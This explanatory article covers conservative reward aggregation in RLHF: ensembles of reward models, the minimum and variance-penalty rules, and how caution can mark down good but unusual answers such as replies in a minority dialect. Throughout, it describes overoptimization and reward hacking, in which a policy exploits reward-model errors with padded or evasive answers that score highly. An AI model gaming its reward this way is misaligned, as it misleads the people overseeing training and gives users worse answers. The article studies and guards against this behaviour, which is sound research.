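# The helpfulness cost of conservative reward aggregation and who bears it

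## What is conservative reward aggregation, and what is it for?

Conservative reward aggregation is a family of rules for combining several automatic quality scores into one, either while training a language model or while choosing among its answers. The scores come from reward models, which are trained on people's (or another AI's) preferences between answers. Every reward model makes mistakes, and a language model trained against one for long enough tends to end up exploiting them. Some developers therefore use several reward models and lower the reward when their scores differ. The simplest such rule takes the lowest score. This makes one model's mistake harder to exploit, but it also marks down good answers that the reward models score differently, which may include answers in minority dialects, specialist answers and unusual ones.

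### How a reward model learns

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Developers usually build it from an existing language model by replacing the last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs this number. The model learns to score responses from comparisons, in which a person or an AI judge sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the person preferred that answer.

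Training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into a probability. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the chance that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ is

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))}}$$

Two equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of $-\log P$ over the dataset.

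The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the predictions. The zero point of a reward model is therefore arbitrary, which is harmless with one model but can cause problems when several are combined.

### How developers use the score

The language model that writes the responses is called the policy. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. After many rounds the policy may have moved a long way from where it started. To hold it back, developers subtract a KL penalty from the reward. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used this full reward to train a model that summarizes Reddit posts:

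$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_0$ is the policy at the start, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The logarithm, averaged over the policy's responses, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Stiennon and colleagues intended the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on.

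Best-of-n leaves the policy unchanged. It draws $n$ responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest reward. This is optimization too, because the returned responses differ from the policy's typical ones. The KL divergence between the two distributions is at most $\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$, which is 1.8 for 16 draws and 8.4 for 12,500, so the distance grows slowly while the compute grows in proportion to $n$. Best-of-n also exposes the weakness of a single scorer, because one response with an anomalously high score wins outright (*Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment*, 2026).

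### Overoptimization

Overoptimization is training or selection that keeps raising the reward model's score while true quality falls. An exploit is a response that scores high because of the reward model's error rather than the response's quality.

Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against one reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty, and asked people to compare the resulting summaries with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

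Measurements like this need a great many human judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got around the expense with a design that most later work copies. A large reward model, the "gold" model, stands in for people:

- The gold model, with 6 billion parameters, scored pairs of responses. The response with the higher gold score counted as the preferred one.
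- This produced 100,000 artificial comparisons, a tenth of which the researchers held back for testing.
- They trained smaller reward models on the comparisons, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
- They optimized a policy against a small model, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n, and used the gold model to check whether the responses had really improved.

The gold score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues described the gold score with the formula $R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty). The gold score therefore peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$ and falls beyond that point. They chose the formula using up to 1,000 draws per prompt, and it held when they tested it on up to 60,000. In their runs, the KL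 penalty worked like stopping early and did not raise the gold score that the policy reached at a given KL, though they warn that this result could depend heavily on training settings.

Random error alone does not explain why quality falls rather than levels off. Suppose each score is true quality plus independent noise. Picking the highest score then partly selects for favorable noise, and if quality and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, only half of the apparent gain is real. But true quality still rises as the score does. A drop must have another cause, and Gao and colleagues mainly suspect that the optimized responses become unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Their example is length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps.

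The same pattern appears in models newer than those of 2022. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using a cheap language model instead of a reward model to grade each answer against a checklist. On a separate medical benchmark, the score from the cheap grader climbed to 72%, while the score from a stronger grader peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. A fixed difference in strictness could explain the gap between the two scores, but not why one fell while the other rose.

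More preference data helps, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000. The best gold score that best-of-n could reach grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which rises only from about 2.5 to 3.6 across that 500-fold increase. Buying more data is therefore an expensive way to improve the gold score, which is part of the appeal of using several reward models.

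The gold-model design measures the gap between a small reward model and a large one. As Gao and colleagues note, it cannot detect any gap between the large model and what people actually want, which limits what it can show about who loses helpfulness.

### Ensembles and aggregation rules

An ensemble is a set of reward models that all score the same response. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on identical data with different random seeds, so the models differed only in the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the data. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) also varied the seed of the original language-model training, which gives more varied scorers but takes much more compute. The ensemble described in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025)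 saves memory by putting ten scoring layers on one shared model. It takes up about 9 gigabytes, where ten separate models would need roughly 90.

The aggregation rule is the formula that turns the ensemble's scores into one reward. If five reward models give a response the scores 5, 4, 3, 1 and −3, the mean is 2, the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 8, and the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 2.8.

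| Rule | Reward | For 5, 4, 3, 1, −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\bar r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i$ | 2 |
| Median | the middle score | 3 |
| Low quantile (40%) | the second-lowest of five | 1 |
| Minimum | $\min_i r_i$ | −3 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | $\bar r - s$ | −0.8 |
| Variance penalty, $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\bar r - \lambda s^2$ | −2 |
| Variance penalty, $\lambda = 1$ | $\bar r - \lambda s^2$ | −6 |

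Every one of these rules would give a reward of 2 to a response that all five models scored at 2. A rule is conservative if it gives less than 2 when the scores average 2 but disagree. The mean is not conservative, and the median isn't either in this example, because it discards the −3 and ends up above the mean. Eisenstein and colleagues write that an aggregation function should return a lower score when the models disagree, and they include the median among the functions they test, but the median instead limits the effect of a single extreme score in either direction.

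A quantile is the value below which a given share of the scores lies. With five models, the 20% quantile is already the lowest score, so a "low quantile" that differs from the minimum has to be the second-lowest. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, avoids this limit by training one reward model to output many quantiles, as an estimate of how widely judgments of a response would spread. Dorka's cautious reward gives extra weight to the low end of that spread.

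Papers call the minimum rule worst-case optimization and the variance penalty uncertainty-weighted optimization. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that both belong, together with the mean, to one formula:

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \left( \frac{1}{k} \sum_i e^{-r_i/\beta} \right)$$

The formula can be read as a game against an imaginary opponent who shifts weight toward the models with low scores and is penalized for doing so. It gives the mean when $\beta$ is very large, because the penalty then prevents any shifting, and the minimum when $\beta$ is close to zero, because the opponent can then shift weight without penalty. For values in between, the variance penalty with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$ approximates the formula, and matches it exactly if the scores are normally distributed.

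The approximation can fail badly, as in the last row of the table. With $\lambda = 1$, the variance penalty gives −6, although no model scored the response below −3. The full formula gives about −2.2. So the minimum, despite the name "worst-case", is not always the harshest rule. The variance estimate is also imprecise with so few scores, and Hahami and colleagues put its relative error at about 71% for five models.

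Statistics offers a separate justification for subtracting the standard deviation. If the scores are a small sample of independent opinions, the mean minus some multiple of the standard deviation is a lower confidence bound, a value that the true average quality probably exceeds. *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument for choosing among sampled answers. The multiple should shrink as the number of opinions grows and increase with the number of answers, since more answers mean more chances for a lucky score.

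Conservative aggregation assumes that a 3 from one reward model means the same as a 3 from another, but each model's zero point is arbitrary. Suppose one of five models adds ten points to every response to a certain prompt. The mean rises by two for every response, so the ranking stays the same. But the inflated model will almost never give the lowest score, so it will rarely affect the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues call the minimum and the median "meaningless" under such shifts. They add a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each preference pair toward zero. Another common step is to subtract each model's average score and divide by its spread, but Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, note that this overall adjustment does not automatically remove shifts that differ from prompt to prompt. Some apparent disagreement about a response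 may therefore be only a leftover shift.

### The case for caution

Coste and colleagues give the main argument for the minimum rule in a sentence: as long as at least one reward model does not overestimate the true reward, the policy cannot profit from the errors of the others. Spelled out for a single response with true quality $q$:

- Suppose at least one model gives the response a score no higher than $q$.
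- The minimum is no higher than that model's score.
- The reward is therefore no higher than $q$, however wildly the other models overrate the response.

If at least one reward model does not overrate any given response the policy can produce, the response that wins under the minimum rule is at least as good as its reward indicates. This can be a different model for different responses. For example, one may detect padded answers and another may detect invented facts. Averaging the scores does not provide this guarantee. Suppose four models correctly score a bad response at 1 and a fifth scores it at 11. The mean is 3, so the bad response beats a good one that all five models score at 2. Under the minimum rule, the bad response scores 1 and the good response wins.

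The argument fails when every reward model makes the same mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues show a long-winded reply that never answers the question, yet every model in an ensemble rates it favorably. A shared error causes no disagreement, so none of the rules can penalize it. Adding more models of the same kind does not help either. According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), as an ensemble that averages its scores grows, the policy approaches the best possible one if the models' errors cancel out, but if the models share a bias, it approaches the policy that scores best under that bias. Averaging also failed in an experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), where a model trained on the average judgment of four evaluators improved at school mathematics for a while, then became less accurate as its reward kept rising.

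The guarantee is also one-sided, since it limits how far a bad response can be overrated but not how far a good response can be underrated. Just as one sound model is enough to stop an exploit, one model that scores an excellent answer too low is enough to give it a low combined score. Coste and colleagues acknowledge that the minimum can carry a performance penalty "due to its highly conservative nature".

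### What "helpfulness cost" means

The helpfulness cost of an aggregation rule is the true quality given up by using it in place of another rule at the same level of optimization. If $y_A$ is the response that results from rule A and $y_B$ the response from rule B, the cost of A relative to B is

$$C(A, B) = \mathbb{E}[q(x, y_B)] - \mathbb{E}[q(x, y_A)]$$

where $q$ is true quality and the average runs over prompts and responses. For best-of-n, the same level of optimization means the same $n$. For reinforcement learning it means the same KL from the starting policy. KL does not work as a yardstick between the two methods, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses up far more of it.

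Conservative aggregation can make a system more helpful. If the minimum stops exploits that the mean lets through, it may deliver better answers overall. Coste and colleagues' experiments mostly support this, while Eisenstein and colleagues found the minimum inferior to the other rules they tried. Whether the minimum helps or hurts probably depends on how hard the system optimizes, since ten thousand draws probably include an exploit to stop but four may not.

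The average answer can improve even when some answers get much worse. Suppose that, across 1,000 prompts, the minimum rule improves 950 answers by 0.1 points each and worsens the other 50 by a full point. The average answer improves by 0.045 points, so the helpfulness cost is negative, yet one answer in twenty loses ten times as much as each of the others gains. A gold model can help estimate the average, but to find out where the losses fall, researchers have to sort the responses by kind, for instance by dialect or field, and compare the rules within each group.

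Reward scores cannot show which people want those responses. If a rule marks down highly technical answers, it hurts the specialists who asked for them, while a beginner with the same question may be better off. It is harder to tell who loses when a rule marks down dialect. Some people who write to a chatbot in African American English may want replies in it, and others may prefer standard American English, so a lower reward for replies in the dialect would harm the first group but might not affect the second.

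## How can the lowest score count against a good but unusual answer?

The minimum rule can undervalue a good answer even if every reward model in the ensemble is right on average. The lowest score tends to fall below the answer's true quality, and it falls further the more the scores differ. A good answer that the models score very differently can therefore lose to a worse one with more consistent scores.

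### How much the minimum deducts

Suppose an answer has true quality $q$, and each of $k$ reward models scores it as $q$ plus an independent error. The errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation (spread) $s$.

With two models, the lower score is the average of the two scores minus half the distance between them. The expected value of that average is $q$. The difference between the scores has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,s$. The average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation, so the average distance is $2s/\sqrt{\pi}$. Half of that is about $0.56s$, so the expected minimum is about $q - 0.56s$.

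The same form holds for any number of models:

$$\mathbb{E}[\min_i r_i] = q - c_k s, \qquad c_k = k \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, \Phi(x)^{k-1} \varphi(x)\, dx$$

Here $\varphi$ is the standard bell curve and $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. The integral, a special case of one in John D. Cook's *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022), gives the expected value of the largest of $k$ errors. By symmetry, the smallest lies equally far below zero. A University of Washington table lists such values for many sample sizes:

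| Reward models, $k$ | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction per unit of spread, $c_k$ | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 |

Adding reward models therefore increases the deduction, even though it also gives better information about the answer. Going from five models to ten reduces the typical error of the average score from $0.45s$ to $0.32s$, but it moves the expected minimum from $1.16s$ to $1.54s$ below the true score.

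The models in a real ensemble usually share training data and a base model, so their errors are correlated. If the errors of any two models have correlation $\rho$, the shared part of the error moves all the scores together and only the rest makes them differ. The deduction then shrinks to $c_k s\sqrt{1-\rho}$, which at $\rho = 0.5$ is 29% smaller than with independent errors.

An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, measured this deduction in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns to act from a fixed set of recorded actions. They trained several networks to estimate the value of each action and used the lowest estimate. On a simulated running task, the estimates varied more for random actions than for recorded ones, so using the lowest reduced the value of random actions much more. The relative penalty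 on random actions grew as the researchers added networks, and this extra caution improved results substantially. But random movements are presumably mostly bad, so a penalty on unusual actions mostly lands on bad ones. An unusual answer to a question may be nonsense or exactly what a small group of people wanted.

### Three answers to one question

Suppose someone asks a chatbot a question in a minority dialect, and the policy drafts three answers for five reward models to score:

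- A standard answer has quality 1.0 and spread 0.3.
- A better answer, in the user's dialect, has quality 1.3 and spread 0.8.
- An exploit has quality 0. Four models correctly score it at 0, and the fifth scores it at 7.

The wider spread for the dialect answer is an assumption, and whether real reward models behave this way is an empirical question. The table gives the expected reward of each answer.

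| Rule | Standard answer | Better answer | Exploit | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.40 | Exploit |
| Median | 1.00 | 1.30 | 0 | Better answer |
| Second-lowest score | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0 | Better answer |
| Minimum | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0 | Standard answer |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.75 | 0.63 | −1.40 | Standard answer |
| Variance penalty, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.96 | 1.04 | −2.52 | Better answer |
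| Variance penalty, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.93 | 0.79 | −6.44 | Standard answer |

The mean fails to stop the exploit, while the minimum stops it but ranks the better answer below the standard one. The median and the milder variance penalty rank all three answers correctly, and the second-lowest score does too, though narrowly.

The minimum ranks the two honest answers in the wrong order whenever $c_k$ exceeds the gap in quality divided by the gap in spread, which here is $0.3/0.5 = 0.6$. The better answer's expected minimum is still higher with two reward models (0.85 to 0.83) but lower with three (0.62 to 0.75). With twelve it drops just below zero, which puts the better answer behind the exploit as well, although that depends on eleven models scoring the exploit at exactly 0. Correlated errors help a little; with five models, the better answer scores higher again once the correlation passes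 about 0.73.

Whether the variance penalty ranks the standard answer above the better one depends on $\lambda$. Afrin and Shihab show that the expected variance of $k$ scores is $s^2 \cdot \frac{k-1}{k}(1-\rho)$, which is $0.8s^2$ for five independent models. That gives 0.07 for the standard answer and 0.51 for the better one, so the penalty reverses their order once $\lambda$ exceeds $0.3/0.44$, or about 0.68. The limit drops to 0.55 if the variance formula divides by $k-1$ instead of $k$, as some papers do. Coste and colleagues found that $\lambda = 0.5$ worked best for best-of-n in their experiments, but the limit of 0.68 comes from invented qualities and spreads, so 0.5 could be safe for some answers and too strict for others.

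### One low score among high ones

The better answer has scores scattered evenly around its true quality. But five scores with a mean of 1.3 and a standard deviation of 0.8 could also be 1.7, 1.7, 1.7, 1.7 and −0.3. Four models rate the answer highly, and the fifth gives it a low score because it handles the dialect badly. The minimum is then −0.3, below the exploit's score of 0.

This pattern is the reverse of the exploit's, which has four low scores and one high one. The exploit's minimum is 1.4 below its mean, or half a standard deviation. The dialect answer's minimum is 1.6 below its mean, or two standard deviations. When five scores are not all equal, the minimum is always between half a standard deviation and two standard deviations below the mean, so the exploit gets the smallest possible deduction relative to its spread and the good answer gets the largest.

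The variance penalty has a different weakness. It treats one very high score and one very low score alike, because it squares each score's distance from the mean. The median gives the dialect answer 1.7 and the exploit 0.

The lone low score is sometimes correct, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell when. Four high scores and one low one are equally consistent with a bad answer that four models overrated and a good answer that one model underrated.

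### What optimization does with the gap

A small gap in reward can produce a large change in what the policy writes. If training runs to its optimum under a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$, the odds of answer $b$ over answer $a$ become

$$\frac{\pi(b \mid x)}{\pi(a \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_0(b \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)} \; e^{(r_b - r_a)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. Take $\beta = 0.25$ and treat the expected rewards in the table above as the actual ones. Under the mean, the better answer leads the standard one by 0.3 points, which multiplies its odds by $e^{1.2}$, or about 3.3. Under the minimum, it trails by 0.28 points, which multiplies its odds by 0.32. The choice of rule therefore changes the odds about tenfold.

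Adding the exploit shows what the minimum offers in return. Suppose the starting policy writes the exploit either 1% or 5% of the time.

| Exploit at the start | Policy | Standard answer | Better answer | Exploit | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | At the start | 90% | 9% | 1% | 1.02 |
| | Trained on the mean | 72% | 24% | 4% | 1.03 |
| | Trained on the minimum | 97% | 3% | 0.1% | 1.01 |
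| 5% | At the start | 86% | 9% | 5% | 0.98 |
| | Trained on the mean | 61% | 21% | 18% | 0.89 |
| | Trained on the minimum | 96% | 3% | 0.4% | 1.01 |

When exploits are rare, taking the minimum score leaves average quality slightly lower than before training. When they are more common, it prevents a clear decline. In both cases the share of dialect answers falls from 9% to 3%, so the person who wanted a dialect answer loses about the same amount however much the minimum helps overall.

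### Why equal disagreement does no harm

Suppose the reward models disagree as much about the standard answer as about the dialect answer, so that both have a spread of 0.8. Taking the minimum now lowers each reward by 0.93, to 0.07 and 0.37. The better answer leads by 0.3 again, so its odds rise by the same factor of 3.3 as under the mean.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt does not change the optimal policy under a KL penalty. A deduction that is equal for all answers to a prompt therefore has no effect on that policy.

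The harm therefore arises when reward models' scores vary more for some answers to a prompt than for others. If the scores vary equally for every possible reply to a dialect speaker, the deduction doesn't change the ranking. The speaker is harmed when the scores vary more for the best answer than for a mediocre one. To establish this harm, researchers would need to compare the spread of scores for different answers to the same prompt, not just show that reward models are less consistent on prompts written in a dialect.

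### Noise

Equal spread removes the systematic deduction but not the effect of chance. The lowest of five scores varies more than their average because it depends mostly on one model's error. For five independent normal scores, the variance of the minimum is about 0.45 times that of a single score, compared with 0.20 times for the mean. *Low Moments for Small Samples* (Hastings, Mosteller and colleagues, 1947) tabulates such variances for samples of up to ten.

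The table below gives the approximate chance of choosing the better of two answers whose true qualities differ by 0.3, when both have the same spread.

| Spread of both answers | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 94% | 85% |
| 0.8 | 72% | 65% |

Both rules make more mistakes when the spread is high. The minimum raises the error rate by nine percentage points at the low spread and seven at the high one. Noise is therefore a second way for the minimum to lose good answers, but in this example the extra loss, unlike the systematic deduction, does not fall mainly on the answers that cause disagreement.

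In the original example, with spreads of 0.3 and 0.8, the deduction and the noise both affect the ranking. The mean ranks the better answer above the standard one about 78% of the time, while the minimum does so a little under a third of the time.

### How much caution the spread justifies

A wide spread is still a good reason to trust a score less. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) give an example of two answers with almost equal estimated rewards, where the slightly higher estimate is much less certain. They argue that the more certain answer is the more reasonable choice, and that preferring the other, as ordinary training does, adds risk for a negligible gain.

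The discount this justifies depends on what one believes about answers in general. Suppose the true quality of answers to a prompt varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A high score with a large error is then partly luck, so the best estimate of quality lies between the observed average and 0.5. If the five models' scores average 1.3 for the dialect answer and 1.0 for the standard one, and their errors are independent, the best estimates are 1.03 and 0.97, so the dialect answer still leads. The justified discount on the dialect answer is 0.27 points, while taking the minimum deducts 0.93 on average. With ten models, the justified discount falls to 0.16 and the minimum's average deduction rises to 1.23.

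The conclusion changes if the models share much of their error. At a correlation of 0.5, the average of five scores is far less informative, and the best estimates become 0.82 for the dialect answer and 0.91 for the standard one. Choosing the standard answer is then sensible given the ensemble's information, even though the dialect answer is better. The scores also disagree less, so the minimum deducts less even though more doubt is justified. The minimum's real advantage is that it stops exploits, such as a score of 7 for a worthless answer, which this arithmetic doesn't cover because they aren't normally distributed errors.

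Barla and colleagues also prove a guarantee for their own cautious method, which trains several policies on separate parts of the preference data and favors answers that have reasonable probability under all of them. They show that the resulting policy is competitive with any policy that the data cover well. This guarantee is useful for common kinds of answers but weak for kinds that rarely appear in the data.

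### The formula behind the rules

The formula with which Hahami and colleagues unite the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty is known in finance as the entropic risk measure. It can be written as a series:

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_i e^{-r_i/\beta}\right) = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2} - \cdots$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the scores, and $\kappa_3$ measures their skew. When $\beta$ is very large, every term after the mean vanishes. To see what happens when $\beta$ is small, take the lowest score, $r_{\min}$, out of the sum:

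$$\tilde r = r_{\min} + \beta \log k - \beta \log \sum_i e^{-(r_i - r_{\min})/\beta}$$

The last sum is always at least 1, because the lowest score itself contributes 1. The reward can therefore exceed the minimum by at most $\beta \log k$, which goes to zero as $\beta$ does. With five models and $\beta = 0.25$, this limit is 0.40 points, so the reward is already close to the minimum.

The variance penalty keeps the first two terms and drops the rest. That loses the skew term, which separates an exploit with one high score, where $\kappa_3$ is positive, from a good answer with one low score, where it is negative. At $\beta = 0.25$ the matching variance penalty has $\lambda = 1/(2\beta) = 2$, and the results differ sharply:

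| Scores | Minimum | Full formula | Variance penalty, $\lambda = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 7 | 0 | 0.06 | −14.3 |
| 1.7, 1.7, 1.7, 1.7, −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The full formula ranks the good answer first, but only narrowly, because it is more sensitive to low scores than to high ones. *RVPO* (2026) uses this kind of soft minimum to combine different training objectives. Each score's influence is proportional to $e^{-r_i/\beta}$, where $1/\beta$ is the paper's "risk coefficient". In the second set of scores, the single low one has 99.9% of the influence at $\beta = 0.25$ and 65% at $\beta = 1$.

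Hahami and colleagues point out that when a variance penalty pushes the reward below every model's score, no distribution over the ensemble's scores could justify that reward. In their example, eight of ten reward models give a suspect response a high score and two flag it. If the eight scores were 5 and the other two −1, the mean would be 3.8 and the variance 5.76, so a penalty with $\lambda = 2$ would lower the reward to −7.7. The two dissenting models are right in this example, but the same ten scores could come from a good answer in dialect that two models misread.

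They propose setting $\lambda$ from the KL coefficient instead of tuning it, although they note that the two kinds of caution can have separate coefficients. A KL coefficient of 0.25 gives $\lambda = 2$, far above the point where the better answer in the example loses its lead. In practice, Coste and colleagues report reinforcement learning with $\lambda = 0.1$ and a KL coefficient of 0.01, for which the formula would give $\lambda = 50$. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely chosen $\lambda$ may be compensating for badly calibrated uncertainty.

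The size of the penalty also depends on the units of the scores. *RASR* (2022), on cautious decision-making under uncertainty, notes that multiplying a quantity by a constant does not multiply its entropic risk by the same constant. If a developer doubles every score, the quality gap in the three-answer example doubles but the variances quadruple, so the highest safe $\lambda$ falls from 0.68 to 0.34. A setting of 0.5 now puts the standard answer first. Doubling the scores never changes a ranking based on the minimum score.

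Penalizing disagreement is not mathematically necessary. Hahami and colleagues derive a second formula from Bayesian inference by asking how likely an answer is to be optimal when its reward is uncertain. This formula has the same form with the signs reversed, and for normally distributed scores it gives $\mu + \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which adds a bonus for uncertainty. They use the cautious version because they want to prevent exploits, and the exploit in the example would win easily with the bonus.

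### Why the models need a common zero point

All the rankings above assume that the reward models share a zero point, but models trained on comparisons don't. When answers are ranked by their lowest score, an arbitrary offset in one model's scores can determine which answer ranks first.

Suppose one model scores answer A at 1.0 and answer B at 1.5, while a second scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.8. The lowest scores are 1.0 for A and 0.8 for B, so A wins. If one point is added to both of the second model's scores, it still scores A 0.4 points higher than B and predicts the same human choices. But the lowest scores are now 1.0 for A and 1.5 for B, so B wins. B has the higher mean score in both cases.

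When one model's scores for a prompt sit far below the others', the minimum repeats that model's ranking, which can also remove the protection against exploits. Suppose the fifth model in the three-answer example, which overrates the exploit, subtracts ten points from every answer to this prompt. Its score for the exploit becomes −3, and its scores for the honest answers fall to around −9. The exploit now wins under the minimum by about six points. It also wins under the variance penalty, because subtracting ten points brings the exploit's scores closer together and spreads the honest answers' scores further apart.

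Using the median limits the effect of a single model whose scores are shifted, but if the models' offsets all differ widely, the median gives the same ranking as the model with the middle offset. The training term that Eisenstein and colleagues use to counter such offsets acts only on prompts in the training data, so it may work less well on kinds of prompts missing from that data, possibly including prompts in dialect.

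Reward models trained to label single responses, for example as toxic or factually supported, already have a fixed zero and need no such term. Barla and colleagues instead subtract a separate baseline for each model and prompt before they take the minimum. A common zero point makes the scores comparable, but it does not remove the deduction for disagreement. The better answer lost in the original example even though the five models had no offsets.

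## What does conservative aggregation gain and cost on average?

Most experiments since 2023 have found that using several reward models together yields better answers than using one. There is weaker evidence that lowering the reward when the models disagree improves answers further. In the two studies that started this line of work, conservative rules for best-of-n did between 3.6 percentage points better and 2.4 points worse than averaging the models' rewards. In reinforcement learning, one study found that conservative rules had a clear advantage, while the other found no consistent advantage across settings.

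Many headline figures come from comparing a conservative ensemble with a single reward model, which changes both the number of models and the aggregation rule. Measuring how much caution itself reduces helpfulness requires comparing a conservative rule with the mean of the same models' scores.

### Two experiments from 2023

Coste and colleagues used the gold-model design, in which a large reward model stands in for people. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 1.4 billion, and the reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. The prompts were everyday instructions, such as explaining cloud computing with an analogy. In one version, they randomly flipped 25% of the gold model's preferences to imitate the disagreement among human annotators, who typically agree with each other only 60–75% of the time. For best-of-n, they drew up to 12,500 answers to each of 1,000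 prompts.

Eisenstein and colleagues trained their reward models on real human preferences for summaries of Reddit posts and replies from a chat assistant. At each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), they trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then used different seeds to turn each one into five reward models. They grouped these into ensembles of five. A "pretraining ensemble" uses reward models built from different language models, while a "fine-tuning ensemble" uses reward models built from the same one, which differ only in the last stage of training.

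Eisenstein and colleagues scored the results with a larger reward model trained on the same human preferences. They report a win rate, the share of prompts for which the selected answer scored higher than one from the policy before any optimization. They drew at most 64 summaries or 32 replies per prompt.

### Best-of-n

In Coste and colleagues' experiment, all three ensemble rules (the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty) raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single model, and by up to about 75% with flipped labels. These percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 is a 75% gain, but if one point is added to every score, the same rise is a 21% gain.

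The win rates in their appendix are more informative. With 44-million-parameter reward models and flipped labels, answers chosen by the mean of five models beat those chosen by a single model on 57.8% of prompts, compared with 58.2% for the variance penalty and 58.3% for the minimum. The three rules differ by half a point, less than the roughly one-point variation across the single models used for comparison. Under all three rules, nearly all of the gain therefore came from using five models instead of one.

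Conservative aggregation made more difference at large $n$. With flipped labels, the gold score eventually fell as $n$ grew under the mean but not under the two conservative rules. The variance penalty also had a larger lead over the mean at the other two model sizes, with 61.3% against 57.7% for the smallest reward models and 73.8% against 72.3% for the largest. Coste and colleagues warn that taking the minimum can reduce performance, but it did not do so in this comparison.

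It did appear with human preferences. The table gives the win rates of Eisenstein and colleagues' pretraining ensembles at the largest number of draws.

| Task | Reward model size | Single model | Mean | Median | Mean minus standard deviation | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 220 million | 68.5% | 72.1% | 71.5% | 73.1% | 72.7% |
| | 770 million | 79.2% | 85.0% | 84.6% | 84.7% | 84.1% |
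| | 3 billion | 85.3% | 90.0% | 88.9% | 89.5% | 88.3% |
| Assistant replies | 220 million | 72.7% | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.8% | 74.1% |
| | 770 million | 75.9% | 79.2% | 78.4% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| | 3 billion | 77.9% | 81.6% | 79.8% | 79.7% | 79.2% |

The minimum beats a single model in every row but comes last among the four ensemble rules in five of the six. The differences between the rules are small, but they are a substantial share of what the ensemble adds. For assistant replies at the largest size, averaging five models adds 3.7 points to the single model's win rate, while taking the minimum adds only 1.3, so the minimum loses about two-thirds of the gain from averaging. For summaries at the same size, it loses about a third.

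Fine-tuning ensembles did worse. On summaries at the largest size, the mean reached 87.3% and the minimum 86.8%. On assistant replies at the smallest size, the minimum over five models reached 72.5%, slightly below the single model's 72.7%.

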